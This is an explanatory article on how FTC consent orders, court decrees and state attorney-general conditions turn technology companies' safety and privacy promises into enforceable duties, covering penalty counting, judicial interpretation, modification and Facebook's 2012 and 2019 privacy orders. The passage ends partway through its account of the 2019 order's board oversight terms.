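# Consent decrees, settlements and attorney-general conditions as binding technology safety obligations

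## How a company's promise becomes an enforceable order

A consent order is a legally binding order that a government agency issues with the company's agreement, usually to end a case without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing. When a judge enters the agreement as the court's own order, it is called a consent decree or a stipulated order. American regulators have used both to turn technology companies' voluntary statements about privacy and safety into duties that a court can enforce. Facebook, Twitter and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid have been subject to such orders. In 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, accepted a looser arrangement, agreeing to conditions set by the attorneys general of Delaware and California so that its corporate restructuring could go ahead. These arrangements differ widely in who checks compliance, what the penalties are for a breach, and who can change the terms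 later.

An AI developer might publish a safety policy on its website, pledging to test every new model for dangerous abilities before release. Even if the company wrote the policy voluntarily and can change it at any time, the policy is a statement to customers while it remains posted. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection and competition agency, enforces that ban. In an overview of its powers, the FTC (2025) explains that a company deceives when something it states, omits or does would probably mislead a reasonable consumer, provided the point is "material". If the developer releases a model without testing it, the pledge is false and the FTC may have grounds for a case.

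A deception case is limited in three ways. The statement must be "material", which roughly means that it matters to a customer's choice, and a company can argue that hardly anyone picks a chatbot for its testing policy. Soft wording such as "we aim to test" is hard to prove false. The company's conduct must also contradict its statement, so a developer that withdraws its pledge before skipping a test has probably said nothing false about the untested model.

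State attorneys general enforce their own states' consumer-protection statutes, which contain similar bans, and many of those statutes allow civil penalties (money paid to the government) for a first offence. The FTC has less power at this stage. According to the law firm FKKS in *What Can You Buy for $51,744*, the agency normally cannot get civil penalties from an advertiser merely for a deceptive advertisement, but can get them once the advertiser violates an FTC rule or a consent order. So the first case against a company often matters less for what it costs the company than for the resulting order, which sets out the promise in a text the company can no longer change alone and exposes it to civil penalties for the next breach.

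### From investigation to order

The FTC's consumer-protection staff start an investigation with a civil investigative demand, which can require documents, testimony, physical objects and written answers. A company that objects can ask the full Commission to narrow or quash the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the Commission can ask a federal district court to enforce it. Most of this process is not public.

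If the FTC's commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company broke the law, and think a case would serve the public, they may issue a complaint setting out the charges. Negotiation formally follows the complaint, but the complaint and settlement can arrive together. The FTC's 1971 complaint against the Reader's Digest Association over sweepstakes mailings was part of the settlement agreement, as the Third Circuit recounted in *United States v. Reader's Digest Association, Inc* (1981). A company that settles signs a consent agreement without admitting liability, accepts a final order and gives up its right to have a court review that order. The FTC then normally takes public comments for thirty days before deciding whether to make the order final.

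A company can litigate instead of settling, first before an administrative law judge (a trial judge inside the agency), then before the commissioners, then in a federal court of appeals. LabMD, a laboratory that ran cancer tests, took this route after a file with the personal details of 9,300 people turned up on a file-sharing network. The FTC issued its complaint in August 2013. The administrative law judge dismissed it, the commissioners reversed that decision in July 2016, and the Eleventh Circuit threw out the resulting order in June 2018, in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*. By then, nearly five years after the complaint, LabMD was no longer in business, which probably discourages other companies from litigating.

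Once an order is in force, the company has to show that it is complying. The oldest method is for the company to report on itself. One order in the FTC (1972) volume of decisions gave the company sixty days to file a detailed, signed report on its compliance. The FTC states that it monitors all its orders, but an agency with many orders and limited staff cannot watch every company closely, and modern orders often require outside review. The order against LabMD, which the law firm Bricker summarised in *LabMD Appeals; Court Grants Temporary Stay*, required routine professional assessments of the laboratory's security program.

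An assessor is an outside firm, paid by the company, that reports periodically on whether the program required by the order exists and works. A monitor is an independent person or firm, appointed under a settlement, who watches compliance continuously and reports to the government or the court. The company commonly pays for the monitor too. The two roles differ in how often the outsider looks, how much the outsider may examine, and whom the outsider answers to. An assessor examines a program at intervals, often against criteria that the company helped to shape, and can miss a decision that executives made between visits. A monitor with real access may hear of that decision before executives make it.

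When the FTC litigates and wins a ruling that a practice is unfair or deceptive, it can seek civil penalties from other companies that knowingly engage in the same practice, even if they took no part in the case. The FTC describes this power as following from a litigated decision, and a consent order does not provide it. If one AI developer settles by signing an order about safety testing, its competitors have no obligations under that order.

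### Four instruments

The FTC's administrative order is only one of the forms that a binding promise can take.

| Instrument | Who issues it | What follows a breach | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency consent order | An agency such as the FTC | A government lawsuit for civil penalties and an injunction | The agency, subject to review in a court of appeals |
| Court consent decree | A judge, on terms the parties negotiated | Contempt of court | The judge |
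| Out-of-court settlement with a state | The attorney general and the company sign it; no judge does | A new lawsuit, over the broken agreement or the original conduct | The two signatories |
| Conditions for not opposing a transaction | The official who could have opposed it | The remedies written into the conditions, or a lawsuit under the official's existing powers | The official and the company, as the conditions provide |

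Consent orders, consent decrees and out-of-court settlements differ mainly in how much the government has to prove to enforce them. Under a consent order or consent decree, it only has to show that the company broke the terms, not that the original conduct was illegal. An out-of-court settlement with a state is closer to a private contract. The state has to start a case to enforce it, and ordinary contract remedies fit safety duties badly because the state has usually lost no money when a company skips a test it agreed to run. Enforcement then depends heavily on whether the settlement provides for an injunction or a fixed payment. States often avoid this problem by filing the settlement with a court, which makes it a consent decree.

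An official who can delay or challenge a transaction, such as a merger or reorganisation, can set conditions for not opposing it. An attorney general may do this through a statement of no objection, a declaration that the office will not oppose the transaction so long as the company meets stated conditions. When a nonprofit is involved, the attorney general's leverage can come from authority over charities. This authority is useful because the FTC Act's definition of a corporation covers companies that do business for their own profit or their members', and so can exclude nonprofits. The official has the most leverage before the deal closes. Afterwards, a court may hesitate to unwind a finished reorganisation over one missed condition, so well-drafted conditions give the official a smaller remedy.

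### Contempt and civil penalties

Contempt is a court's power to compel obedience to its own orders and to punish disobedience. Where the FTC holds a court injunction, it can file a motion instead of a new lawsuit, asking the judge to make the company explain why it should not be held in contempt. At the hearing, according to the Eleventh Circuit, the agency must show by clear and convincing proof that the company did what the injunction forbade and had the ability to comply. This is a heavier burden than the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". The judge then chooses a sanction, such as a fine that runs until the company obeys.

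The Commission, not a court, issues an FTC consent order, so breaching one is not contempt. To enforce the order, the Attorney General, or in some circumstances the Commission itself, has to sue in a federal district court under Section 5(l) of the FTC Act. The court can impose a civil penalty for each violation and issue its own injunction, and a company that disobeys that injunction is in contempt.

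The text of Section 5(l) allows a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, but inflation adjustments have raised the maximum. It was $41,484 when the Eleventh Circuit decided LabMD's case. The eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) puts it at $53,088 for penalties that courts assess after January 17, 2025, even if the violation happened earlier. The yearly adjustment depends on October's consumer price index, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not release for October 2025 because of the government shutdown. The White House budget office therefore cancelled the 2026 adjustments across the government, according to the Federal Maritime Commission's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026).

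The ceiling is a multiplication:

maximum penalty = number of violations × $53,088

The maximum penalty depends mostly on how violations are counted. Suppose a consent order requires a developer to finish a named safety test before it releases a model. The developer releases one without the test and leaves it on the market for 90 days, during which a million people use it. At $53,088 per violation, the maximum penalty is $53,088 if the breach counts as a single violation, $4,777,920 if each day counts separately, and about $53.1 billion if each user does.

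Section 5(l) counts violations by the day when there is a "continuing failure" to obey a final order. The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted that phrase in *United States v. ITT Continental Baking Co* (1975). An FTC consent order had barred a large bakery company, for ten years, from "acquiring" other bakeries without permission. The company acquired interests in some anyway. The trial judge treated each purchase as a single event and fined the company $5,000 for each of the two violations he found; the government had asked for $1,000 a day. The justices held, five to four, that "acquiring" lasted as long as the company kept what it had bought, so daily penalties were available. Otherwise, they reasoned, the penalty would become a minor tax on a profitable breach. They noted that in the kind of violation Congress meant to count daily, the public's harm and the violator's gain both grow with time,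 and the violator could end the harm if it wanted to. An untested model that stays on sale seems to fit that description, while a late report that nobody relied on fits less well.

The best precedent for counting violations by the person is the Reader's Digest case. The company's consent order forbade it to use or distribute simulated checks and other "confusingly simulated" items of value. In 1973 it began mailing "travel checks" that appeared to promise a hundred dollars a month for life. FTC staff objected in April, and in May the company agreed to stop after the end of June, but it mailed over four million more before then. A second promotion the next year used imitation bonds. The government sued, and *United States v. Reader's Digest Ass'n, Inc* (1980), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, sets out the dispute over how to count the violations. The company counted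 six mass mailings and argued that the law allowed a penalty of no more than $35,000, while the government counted each of the 17,940,521 items sent.

The court adopted the government's count and imposed a $1.75 million penalty, which the Third Circuit affirmed. The penalty was fifty times what the company said was the limit, but slightly under ten cents a letter. Even the older maximum of $5,000 per violation would have permitted a total near $90 billion. The statute sets no minimum and the trial judge has wide discretion over the amount, so the theoretical maximum is a poor predictor of the actual penalty, though it surely affects how companies bargain. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 was negotiated.

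Violations can also be counted in other units. In *United States v. JB Williams Company, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 1973), the government charged 100 broadcasts of eleven television advertisements as 100 violations, without counting viewers, and sought $500,000 from each defendant. The unit depends largely on the wording of the order. An order against "distributing" something suggests counting the things distributed, and a false safety statement shown to each user is rather like a mailed letter. A duty to maintain an internal testing program is one continuing obligation, so a court would more naturally count the days of noncompliance.

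### How courts read the text

A company that signs an order agrees to its wording, and courts are reluctant to hold it to anything more. The leading case began in 1920, when the government sued the country's five largest meatpackers for trying to monopolise the food supply. The same day, the companies denied the charges and agreed to a consent decree that kept them out of the grocery trade. Half a century later, the bus company Greyhound bought a majority stake in Armour, one of the five. Greyhound had subsidiaries that ran restaurants and canteens, and the government argued that the purchase joined two businesses the decree was meant to keep apart.

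In *United States v. Armour & Co* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court held by four votes to three that a consent decree barring Armour from carrying on a grocery business or owning an interest in one did not bar a company with a grocery business from owning Armour. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote for the majority that a consent decree has no purpose of its own, because the parties' purposes are usually opposed and the text records what each had the bargaining power and skill to get. A court must therefore find the decree's scope within its "four corners", since the defendant gave up its right to a trial in exchange for only those terms. Marshall also noted that the paragraph restricting the meatpackers' controlling shareholders did not extend to their "successors and assigns", although another paragraph used that phrase for the companies. If it had, he thought, the government would have had a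 fairly persuasive argument.

Later courts have loosened the rule a little. In the bakery case, the U.S. Supreme Court treated a consent order as basically a contract, and used the FTC's complaint and an appendix to the parties' agreement to decide what "acquiring" meant. The Third Circuit went further with Reader's Digest. The company argued that "confusingly simulated" required proof that real consumers had been confused. The judges looked at the sample check in the original complaint, which the agreement allowed them to do, and read the order in light of its "principal purpose". That phrase is hard to reconcile with Marshall's claim that a decree has no purpose. Perhaps courts will use purpose to choose between meanings the words can bear, but not to add a duty the words leave out.

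Drafters who respond to Armour by writing broadly risk having the order struck down, as happened in LabMD. The FTC had ordered the laboratory to maintain an information security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal data, with safeguards appropriate to the laboratory's size and the sensitivity of the data. The Eleventh Circuit assumed, for argument's sake, that LabMD's security had been unlawfully poor, but it still struck down the order because it did not prohibit any specific practice.

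The judges illustrated the problem with a hypothetical attempt at enforcement. The FTC complains that LabMD's program lacks some measure, "x". LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program does not need x, and the FTC's equally qualified expert testifies that it does. The judge cannot tell from the order which expert is right, so the FTC cannot prove a breach by clear and convincing evidence. If the judge orders x anyway, he has rewritten the order at a hearing meant only to enforce it. The FTC may later return to ask for y, and then z, until the court is in effect running the company. The Eleventh Circuit applied the same requirement of specific terms to agency orders and court injunctions, since a party that breaks either faces severe sanctions. It also warned that punishing a company under an imprecise order may deny it due process.

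The decision is binding precedent only for federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but the FTC Act lets a company challenge an order in any circuit where it does business, so a national technology company could often bring its challenge there. A company that signs a consent order, rather than litigating as LabMD did, gives up the review that LabMD won and could normally argue vagueness only later, as a defence when the government sues over a breach. Still, the reasoning bears directly on AI safety, where "reasonable" and "appropriate" are the obvious words to use. A duty to "maintain a reasonable safety program" is likely to lead to the battle of experts that the judges described. A judge can apply a duty to complete a named test, keep the results and withhold release until a named officer signs them. But under Armour, the company would not have to run a better test that somebody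 invents two years later.

Deception cases have an advantage here because, when a company has said exactly what it will do, the FTC can put the company's own words into the order. The FTC charged LabMD with unfairness, which doesn't require a promise, so it had to supply its own standard of good security.

### How the terms change later

Some orders last a long time. The FTC's order against LabMD would have run until at least 2036, and the meatpackers' decree had no end date. Technology will change in that time, so the rules for changing an order matter nearly as much as its original terms.

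A party that wants to change a consent decree has to persuade the judge. In 1932, when the meatpackers asked for relief from the same decree that later governed Armour, the Supreme Court required them to show "grievous wrong". The Court relaxed that strict test in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), a case about a Boston jail. A 1979 decree had promised pretrial detainees single cells in a new building, on a forecast that the number of male prisoners would fall from 245 to 226. The number rose, and in 1989 the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells. The lower courts refused. The Supreme Court sent the case back, holding that the party seeking the change must show a significant change in facts or law, and that the modification must be suitably tailored to that change.

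A change in facts can justify modifying a decree if it makes compliance substantially more onerous, if unforeseen obstacles make the decree unworkable, or if enforcing it as written would harm the public. Inconvenience is not enough. A party ordinarily cannot rely on an event it anticipated when it signed, and to do so it must also show that it agreed in good faith and made a reasonable effort to comply. An AI company that fully expected rapid progress when it signed a decree would therefore have trouble citing that progress as grounds for modification. According to the summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail*, a modification should only resolve the problems that the change created, and should not rewrite the decree down to the constitutional minimum.

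It is less clear whether such a company could use the relaxed test. The Court was discussing "institutional reform" decrees, which govern jails and other public bodies, and relied on the public's interest in how those institutions run. Goldfarb's *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell* (1997) found the lower courts divided over how far the relaxed test should apply outside institutional reform.

The rules for changing an FTC order are different, and more favourable to the government. Section 5(b) of the FTC Act lets the Commission reopen a final order after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The Commission may alter the order or set it aside when it believes that changed conditions of fact or law require it or "if the public interest shall so require". The second ground has no counterpart in the Rufo test. The company need not agree, but it has sixty days to seek review in a court of appeals. A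 company can also ask the Commission to change an order. If it satisfactorily shows that changed conditions require a modification, the Commission must reopen the order. The Commission must rule on the request within 120 days.

The Commission can tighten an order, but it has not always found the evidence to use that power fully. In April 1972, a month before the bakery company's ten-year ban on acquisitions expired, the FTC ordered the company to show cause why the ban should not continue until 1977. An administrative law judge recommended the extension. The commissioners refused it in 1974 because they lacked adequate proof that concentration had increased in the relevant local markets. They instead required only that the company notify them at least sixty days before it bought an interest in another bakery.

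## Facebook's 2012 privacy order and the assessments that missed its breach

In 2009 Facebook's privacy pages told users that they could "control who can see" their profiles, with settings such as "Only Friends". The settings had no effect on the games, quizzes and other outside apps that ran on Facebook. An app that someone had authorised could often collect the birthdays, photos, hometowns and status updates of that person's friends, whatever settings those friends had chosen. Users could block this only on a separate page, and the text beside the link to that page mentioned "applications you use on Facebook". According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2012), people who used no apps had no reason to click the link.

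The misleading settings were the first of eight counts in the complaint. The FTC published the complaint and a proposed settlement on November 29, 2011, according to its case page, *In the Matter of Facebook, Inc., a corporation* (2012).

| Count | What Facebook told users | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Privacy settings could limit a profile to chosen groups, such as "Only Friends" | Apps that the user's friends had installed could read the profile anyway |
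| 2 | Changes in December 2009 would give users "more control" | The changes overrode users' existing choices and exposed friend lists, profile pictures and other details, without adequate disclosure |
| 3 | Users could keep those same details private | Facebook dropped the promise for information it had already collected, without users' informed consent |
| 4 | An app would get only the information it needed to work | Until July 2010, a television quiz could read a user's relationship status and the web address of every photo |
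| 5 | Facebook did not share users' information with advertisers | From at least September 2008 to May 2010, it often passed advertisers the ID of a user who clicked on an advertisement |
| 6 | Apps with a "Verified" badge had passed a detailed review | Facebook charged developers up to $375 for the review and checked the apps' security no more than any other app's |
| 7 | Nobody could see the photos and videos in a deleted or deactivated account | Facebook still served them to anyone who had the file's web address |
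| 8 | Facebook complied with the US-EU Safe Harbor, a framework for transferring personal data from Europe | Facebook broke the framework's principles on notice and choice |

Count 3 is the only count that alleges unfairness instead of deception, which let the FTC challenge Facebook for acting against a promise it had already withdrawn. Facebook had collected information while promising that users could hide it, and the FTC argued that dropping the promise for information it already had was unfair. About 586,000 users had blocked their friends' apps from seeing anything about them, and the December 2009 changes overrode those choices for the details that became public. No court ruled on the argument, because Facebook settled.

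Facebook admitted none of the allegations. Three commissioners supported the settlement and one took no part. The fifth, J. Thomas Rosch, dissented, partly because Facebook "expressly denies the allegations" in the agreement it signed (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch*, 2012). The FTC issued the final order, docket C-4365, on July 27, 2012, and announced it on August 10.

### What the order required

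The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) banned Facebook from misrepresenting, "expressly or by implication", how far users could control their information, what steps they had to take to control it, and how much of it third parties could get. This ban covers the conduct in Count 1 almost exactly. Facebook also had to cut off third parties' access to information on its servers within thirty days of a user deleting it.

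The order required Facebook to get a user's "affirmative express consent" before sharing their private information with a third party in a way that materially exceeded their settings. Facebook had to ask separately from its privacy policy and state what it would share and with what kinds of recipient. The rule had an exception for sharing that another user started, if that user could already see the information and the sharing did not materially exceed the first user's settings. Sharing through an app that a friend installed arguably fit the exception, since Facebook's default app settings allowed it. That may be why the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) quotes the ban on misrepresentation but not the consent rule in its account of the order.

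Facebook also had to maintain a "comprehensive privacy program" that was "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks, with controls appropriate to its size and the sensitivity of the information. The Eleventh Circuit later found similar wording too vague to enforce against LabMD. But the order also required Facebook to put named employees in charge, identify "reasonably foreseeable, material risks", test its safeguards regularly and adjust the program based on the results.

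An outside professional had to assess the program after the first 180 days and then every two years for twenty years. The assessor had to be "qualified, objective, independent" and have at least three years' experience in privacy. Each assessment had to list Facebook's privacy controls, explain why they suited the company and how they met the order's requirements for the program, and certify that they worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of privacy throughout the period. Facebook had to send the FTC the first assessment but could keep the later ones on file unless the FTC asked for them.

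The privacy lawyer Megan Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, collected what FTC officials had expected of these reviews. David Vladeck, who ran the agency's consumer-protection bureau, predicted in 2012 that auditors would make sure Facebook and Google, which had signed a similar order, were "actually meeting the commitments laid out in their privacy policy". Jim Kohm, of the enforcement division, thought a review might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and he didn't want an auditor who would rubber-stamp the companies' procedures.

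### Attestations and audits

Facebook had to obtain the assessments itself, so it chose and paid the assessor, though an FTC official could reject its choice. It picked PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), one of the largest accounting firms. PwC carried out a type of review called an attestation.

In an attestation, the company's managers first describe the program in broad statements, or "assertions", and list the specific procedures, or "controls", that support each one. In a letter to FTC staff, Facebook (2015) counted nine assertions and 61 controls. The assessor then tests whether each listed control exists and operates, and gives an opinion on the program as the managers have described it.

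The tests can be undemanding. Gray notes that an "inquiry" test may only involve asking employees whether the managers' statements are true. The accounting profession's standards require only a "reasonable basis" for a conclusion, and in practice a written policy often counts as evidence, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019).

People use the word "audit" loosely in this field, and accountants class an attestation as one kind of audit. *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, draws a more useful distinction between an audit, which measures a company against criteria fixed in advance, and an assessment, which certifies that the company meets a standard it set for itself. Gizmodo Australia quoted the security specialist Alec Muffett comparing this sort of certification to a high jump in which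 the athlete designs the bar.

Reviewers also differ in how closely they look at practice. In an example Gray borrows, one reviewer checks that a company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while another tries to open an account with a weak one. Similarly, if an AI developer lists "staff complete a risk review before each release" as a control, an assessor can confirm that staff filled in the forms without learning whether the reviews were any good.

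Gray argues that an attestation with sufficiently detailed criteria would look very much like an audit. But Facebook could choose the criteria for its attestations and change them after a bad result.

It did so after PwC's first assessment, in 2013. Facebook had given several phone and device makers access to users' data so that they could build Facebook features into their products. One of Facebook's controls required it to check that these companies followed its policies. PwC found only "limited evidence" of the checks, and warned that without comprehensive monitoring it was harder to detect badly implemented privacy settings. TheWrap's *Facebook Failed to Monitor How Device Makers Accessed User Data* reported that the version of the assessment the FTC released in June 2018 left the warning out. The public learned of the warning only from a letter Facebook sent to Senator Ron Wyden that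 year.

Facebook replaced the control. As MLex describes the letter, the new control required device makers to agree to Facebook's data-use policy, and PwC reported no exceptions when it tested this in the next two assessments. Getting device makers to agree to a policy is much easier than checking whether they follow it. A Facebook spokesperson told TheWrap that the company had since addressed the issues, but didn't say when.

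### Cambridge Analytica and the 2017 assessment

PwC's third assessment covered February 12, 2015 to February 11, 2017. The firm concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance of privacy throughout those two years.

In December 2015, ten months into the period covered by PwC's assessment, Facebook's executives learned that the political data firm Cambridge Analytica had misappropriated users' information. The firm had obtained the data through an app, affecting as many as 87 million people. Facebook did not tell them at the time, and CBS News reported that PwC's assessment does not make clear whether Facebook told PwC. The public copy of the assessment is 54 pages long, and the Daily Herald noted that it is too heavily redacted for readers to tell exactly what PwC studied.

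Either the managers' description left out the most important privacy failure of the period and PwC did not know about it, or PwC knew and decided that the failure did not affect its opinion or fell outside the listed controls. The FTC received a clean report in both cases, though the second would be worse for PwC.

The Department of Justice later described the conditions that made this kind of misuse likely. Facebook generally did not vet app developers before giving them access to data. Developers ticked a box agreeing to its rules, so users' protection depended on how well Facebook enforced those rules afterwards. The government alleged that Facebook enforced them inadequately, that a developer's financial value to the company influenced how it responded to violations, and that it never disclosed this uneven treatment to its assessor, PwC. The nondisclosure allegation is separate from hiding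 Cambridge Analytica, but it concerns the same weakness, since PwC could hardly test a practice that managers had not described.

Facebook had also resumed the conduct in Count 1. Around the time of the settlement, it added a warning to its privacy settings page that people could share a user's information with apps. It removed the warning about four months after the order took effect, while friends' apps could still collect the data and the control that blocked them remained on a separate page. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would end this access, giving existing apps another year. Dozens of favoured developers kept the access after the deadline under private arrangements, some until June 2018. The Department of Justice alleged that at least tens of millions of Americans had relied on the deceptive settings and statements.

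### Gray's study and the FTC's response

Gray worked for the FTC when she published her study in April 2018, but she wrote it in her own time, as a fellow at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. She relied on the public, redacted versions of Google's and Facebook's assessments, which she read alongside the orders and the accounting profession's guidance.

Google's first assessment, also by PwC, was 22 pages long. It tested seven statements that Gray considered "so vague or duplicative as to be meaningless", including that Google had a written privacy program and that employees worked on it. Facebook's assessor had to explain why the controls suited the company's size and the sensitivity of its data. It repeated those words from the order and then cited the criteria that Facebook's managers had developed. In a passage of the 2017 assessment that Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared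 Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) reproduced, PwC again used the order's wording, stating that Facebook had identified "reasonably foreseeable, material risks, both internal and external".

Gray also noted that the assessments did not appear to trace where personal data went inside or outside the companies, which she regarded as the usual core of a privacy audit. She found no sign that the assessors had checked whether users understood what they were agreeing to, or compared the companies' conduct with executives' public promises about privacy. The assessments also left out known violations. Google's covered a period in which the company bypassed the privacy settings of Apple's Safari browser, but the public version does not mention it. The FTC acted on that case after The Wall Street Journal reported it, while PwC found that Google had a comprehensive program. Facebook was therefore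 not the only company to receive a clean report despite a privacy violation.

The redactions limit what Gray could show, since some of the work that seems missing may be in the passages the public can't see. For example, PwC's warning about device makers, which came to light after she published, showed that the assessor had been more critical than the public version suggested. But Facebook's response to the warning also supports her main argument, that the company had too much control over the criteria.

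Some of her proposals needed no new order. The FTC could reject attestations outright, demand revised assessments, or tell an assessor in writing beforehand what it expected. It could also run its own review, because the order required Facebook to keep documents that cast doubt on its compliance and to answer requests for written reports within ten days. For future orders, she suggested that the FTC hire and direct the assessor while the company paid. Federal law restricts agencies from spending money that Congress has not appropriated, but she thought a properly drafted order could avoid this problem. She also wanted assessors to examine credible complaints from the public, boards of directors to be accountable for compliance, and companies to have an incentive to report their own violations.

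An FTC spokesperson initially responded by telling Gizmodo Australia that the article represented Gray's personal opinion, without addressing the evidence. According to her study, when former commissioner William Kovacic called for a review of the agency's monitoring, an FTC spokesman answered that the Commission believed the privacy audits "work".

The agency's position had changed by March 2019, when its chairman, Joe Simons, told MLex that it was looking at the assessment requirement. Vladeck, by then a law professor, said "we probably would write them differently" now. In January 2020 Andrew Smith, who headed the consumer-protection bureau, described tougher terms in *New and improved FTC data security orders* (2020). Assessors would have to identify the evidence for their conclusions, including independent sampling, interviews and document review. They would have to keep their papers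 and could not withhold them from the FTC by claiming certain privileges. The FTC could also reconsider its approval of each assessor every two years.

These changes address the quality of the evidence more directly than the question of who sets the criteria. Milch and Bieler (2020), in *A New Decade and New Cybersecurity Orders at the FTC*, noted that the new orders had dropped "reasonableness" as their standard, but thought the replacement was little better as a basis for the program. Some evidence suggests that a redesigned assessor role can produce a more critical report. The assessor under Facebook's 2019 order found "gaps and weaknesses" in the company's new program, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*.

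### Weak terms or weak enforcement

Weak terms probably do not explain why the FTC missed the breach involving Facebook's privacy settings. The order banned misleading statements about users' control over their information, and the FTC had already brought a count about the same problem. Anyone with an account could have seen that Facebook had removed its warning, so the FTC did not need an assessor to find out or a better-drafted order to act. Yet it never charged Facebook with a violation between 2012 and 2018, despite numerous complaints, according to EPIC's *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order*, a timeline by a privacy group that had complained about the company since 2009. The order's existing terms later supported the case that Facebook settled for $5 billion.

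FTC staff read the assessments. They received the second and third reports and wrote to Facebook after each, in June 2015 and June 2017, so the clause that let Facebook keep later assessments in its files made little difference. But Facebook's replies show that the staff's questions were about companies Facebook had acquired. In 2017 the staff seem to have set out their understanding and asked Facebook to confirm it, which it did. PwC addressed its answers to Facebook, "our client", to pass on to the staff, though in 2015 it offered to speak to them directly.

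In 2017 the FTC brought a penalty case against another company already under an order, the college-savings business Upromise, alleging in part that its assessments were "impermissibly narrow in scope". The resulting order let the FTC approve the next assessor and the scope and design of the assessment. Gray cites the case as a precedent for demanding better assessments from Google and Facebook.

The order's terms were a bigger obstacle when the misconduct was inside the company, because outsiders could not see how Facebook treated developers who broke its rules. The order required Facebook to notify the FTC of corporate changes such as mergers, but not of a developer's misuse of data. Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that Facebook had no legal duty to report Cambridge Analytica, and he was probably right, judging by the text of the notice clause. FTC staff could have demanded the documents,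 but they would have had to suspect something first.

The order required PwC to certify Facebook's privacy program, but not to check whether Facebook's statements to users were true or whether it had obtained their consent. It also let PwC use procedures "generally accepted in the profession", which gave Facebook a good argument that an attestation was enough. The order's definition of "third party" excluded service providers, and Facebook claimed that the device makers were service providers. The FTC had PwC's 2013 warning about the device makers, but might have lost a case over it.

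A favorable assessment can even make enforcement harder. When the FTC pursued the identity-protection company LifeLock in 2015, Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented, arguing that the agency should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it. Her view did not prevail, but a company in Facebook's position would probably make the same argument in court. Gray wanted the FTC to state in advance that passing an assessment does not protect a company from enforcement.

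Weak enforcement better explains the years of misleading settings, but the order's terms did more to keep the FTC from learning about Cambridge Analytica. The two problems are connected, because outside assessments were supposed to make up for the agency's small staff. Kovacic told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap". A clause requiring Facebook to report any developer's misuse of data within a few weeks would have cost the FTC almost nothing and obliged Facebook to tell it about Cambridge Analytica by early 2016.

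## Facebook's 2019 order, the $5 billion penalty and the attempt to tighten the order

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order to settle charges that it had broken the 2012 one. Under the new order, when Facebook confirms that an outside developer has misused the data of 500 or more users, it must report the incident to the FTC and the assessor within thirty days. It must then update them every thirty days until it has finished investigating. A clause like this would have brought Cambridge Analytica to the FTC's attention. But the deadline runs from the moment Facebook has "verified or otherwise confirmed" the misuse, so a slow investigation delays the report.

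The settlement consists of two documents. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) imposes the penalty and requires Facebook to let the FTC reopen its 2012 case. An attached FTC order replaces the 2012 terms and lasts at least twenty years. It took effect in 2020, so the FTC calls it the 2020 order. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, has since disputed with the FTC whether the court or the agency has the power to change the 2020 order.

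### What the government alleged

The Justice Department's *Plaintiff's Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order* (2019) lists the six counts in the complaint the department filed for the FTC. Counts 1 and 2 concerned settings that let users limit a post to friends but still let those friends' apps collect it. Facebook had also launched two tools, Privacy Shortcuts in late 2012 and Privacy Checkup in 2014, which it claimed would help users manage their privacy. According to the Federal Trade Commission (2019), Facebook did not tell users in either tool that friends' apps could get their data even on the strictest settings, unless users opted out on a separate page.

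Count 3 concerned the developers who kept this access after Facebook had announced its end. Count 4 alleged that Facebook went easier on rule-breaking developers who made it money. The *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) cites internal documents under which Facebook would let apps that spent more than a certain amount on advertising keep collecting excessive data and would cut off those that spent less. The complaint also alleged that Facebook still did not know how much data it had improperly released, or to which developers.

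The last two counts concerned facial recognition and phone numbers rather than apps. In April 2018 Facebook updated its data policy in a way that implied facial recognition was off unless users turned it on, although it was already on by default for about 60 million of them (Count 5). Facebook had also asked people for their phone numbers to secure their accounts, without saying it would use the numbers for advertising (Count 6).

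Count 6 is the only count that alleged a violation of the FTC Act itself instead of the 2012 order, probably because the order's ban on misrepresentation lacked the word "use." The Justice Department listed a ban on misrepresenting the "use" of information among the new order's additions, so charging Facebook under the old ban would have invited an argument about its wording. Count 4 had a different weakness, because it relied on the duty to maintain a "reasonably designed" privacy program, wording much like that of the failed LabMD order. By settling, the government avoided defending that wording.

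None of the six counts directly addressed Cambridge Analytica's misuse of data. The FTC brought separate cases against the firm, its former chief executive Alexander Nix, and Aleksandr Kogan, the developer whose app had collected the data. Nix and Kogan accepted restrictions on how they could do business.

### Directors, compliance officers and the chief executive

In 2019 Mark Zuckerberg was Facebook's chief executive, chairman and controlling shareholder. The order required Facebook to create a board privacy committee of independent directors who understand privacy and compliance. The committee meets at least four times a year. Each quarter, managers brief it on the privacy program and any material risks, and it meets the assessor, partly without managers present.

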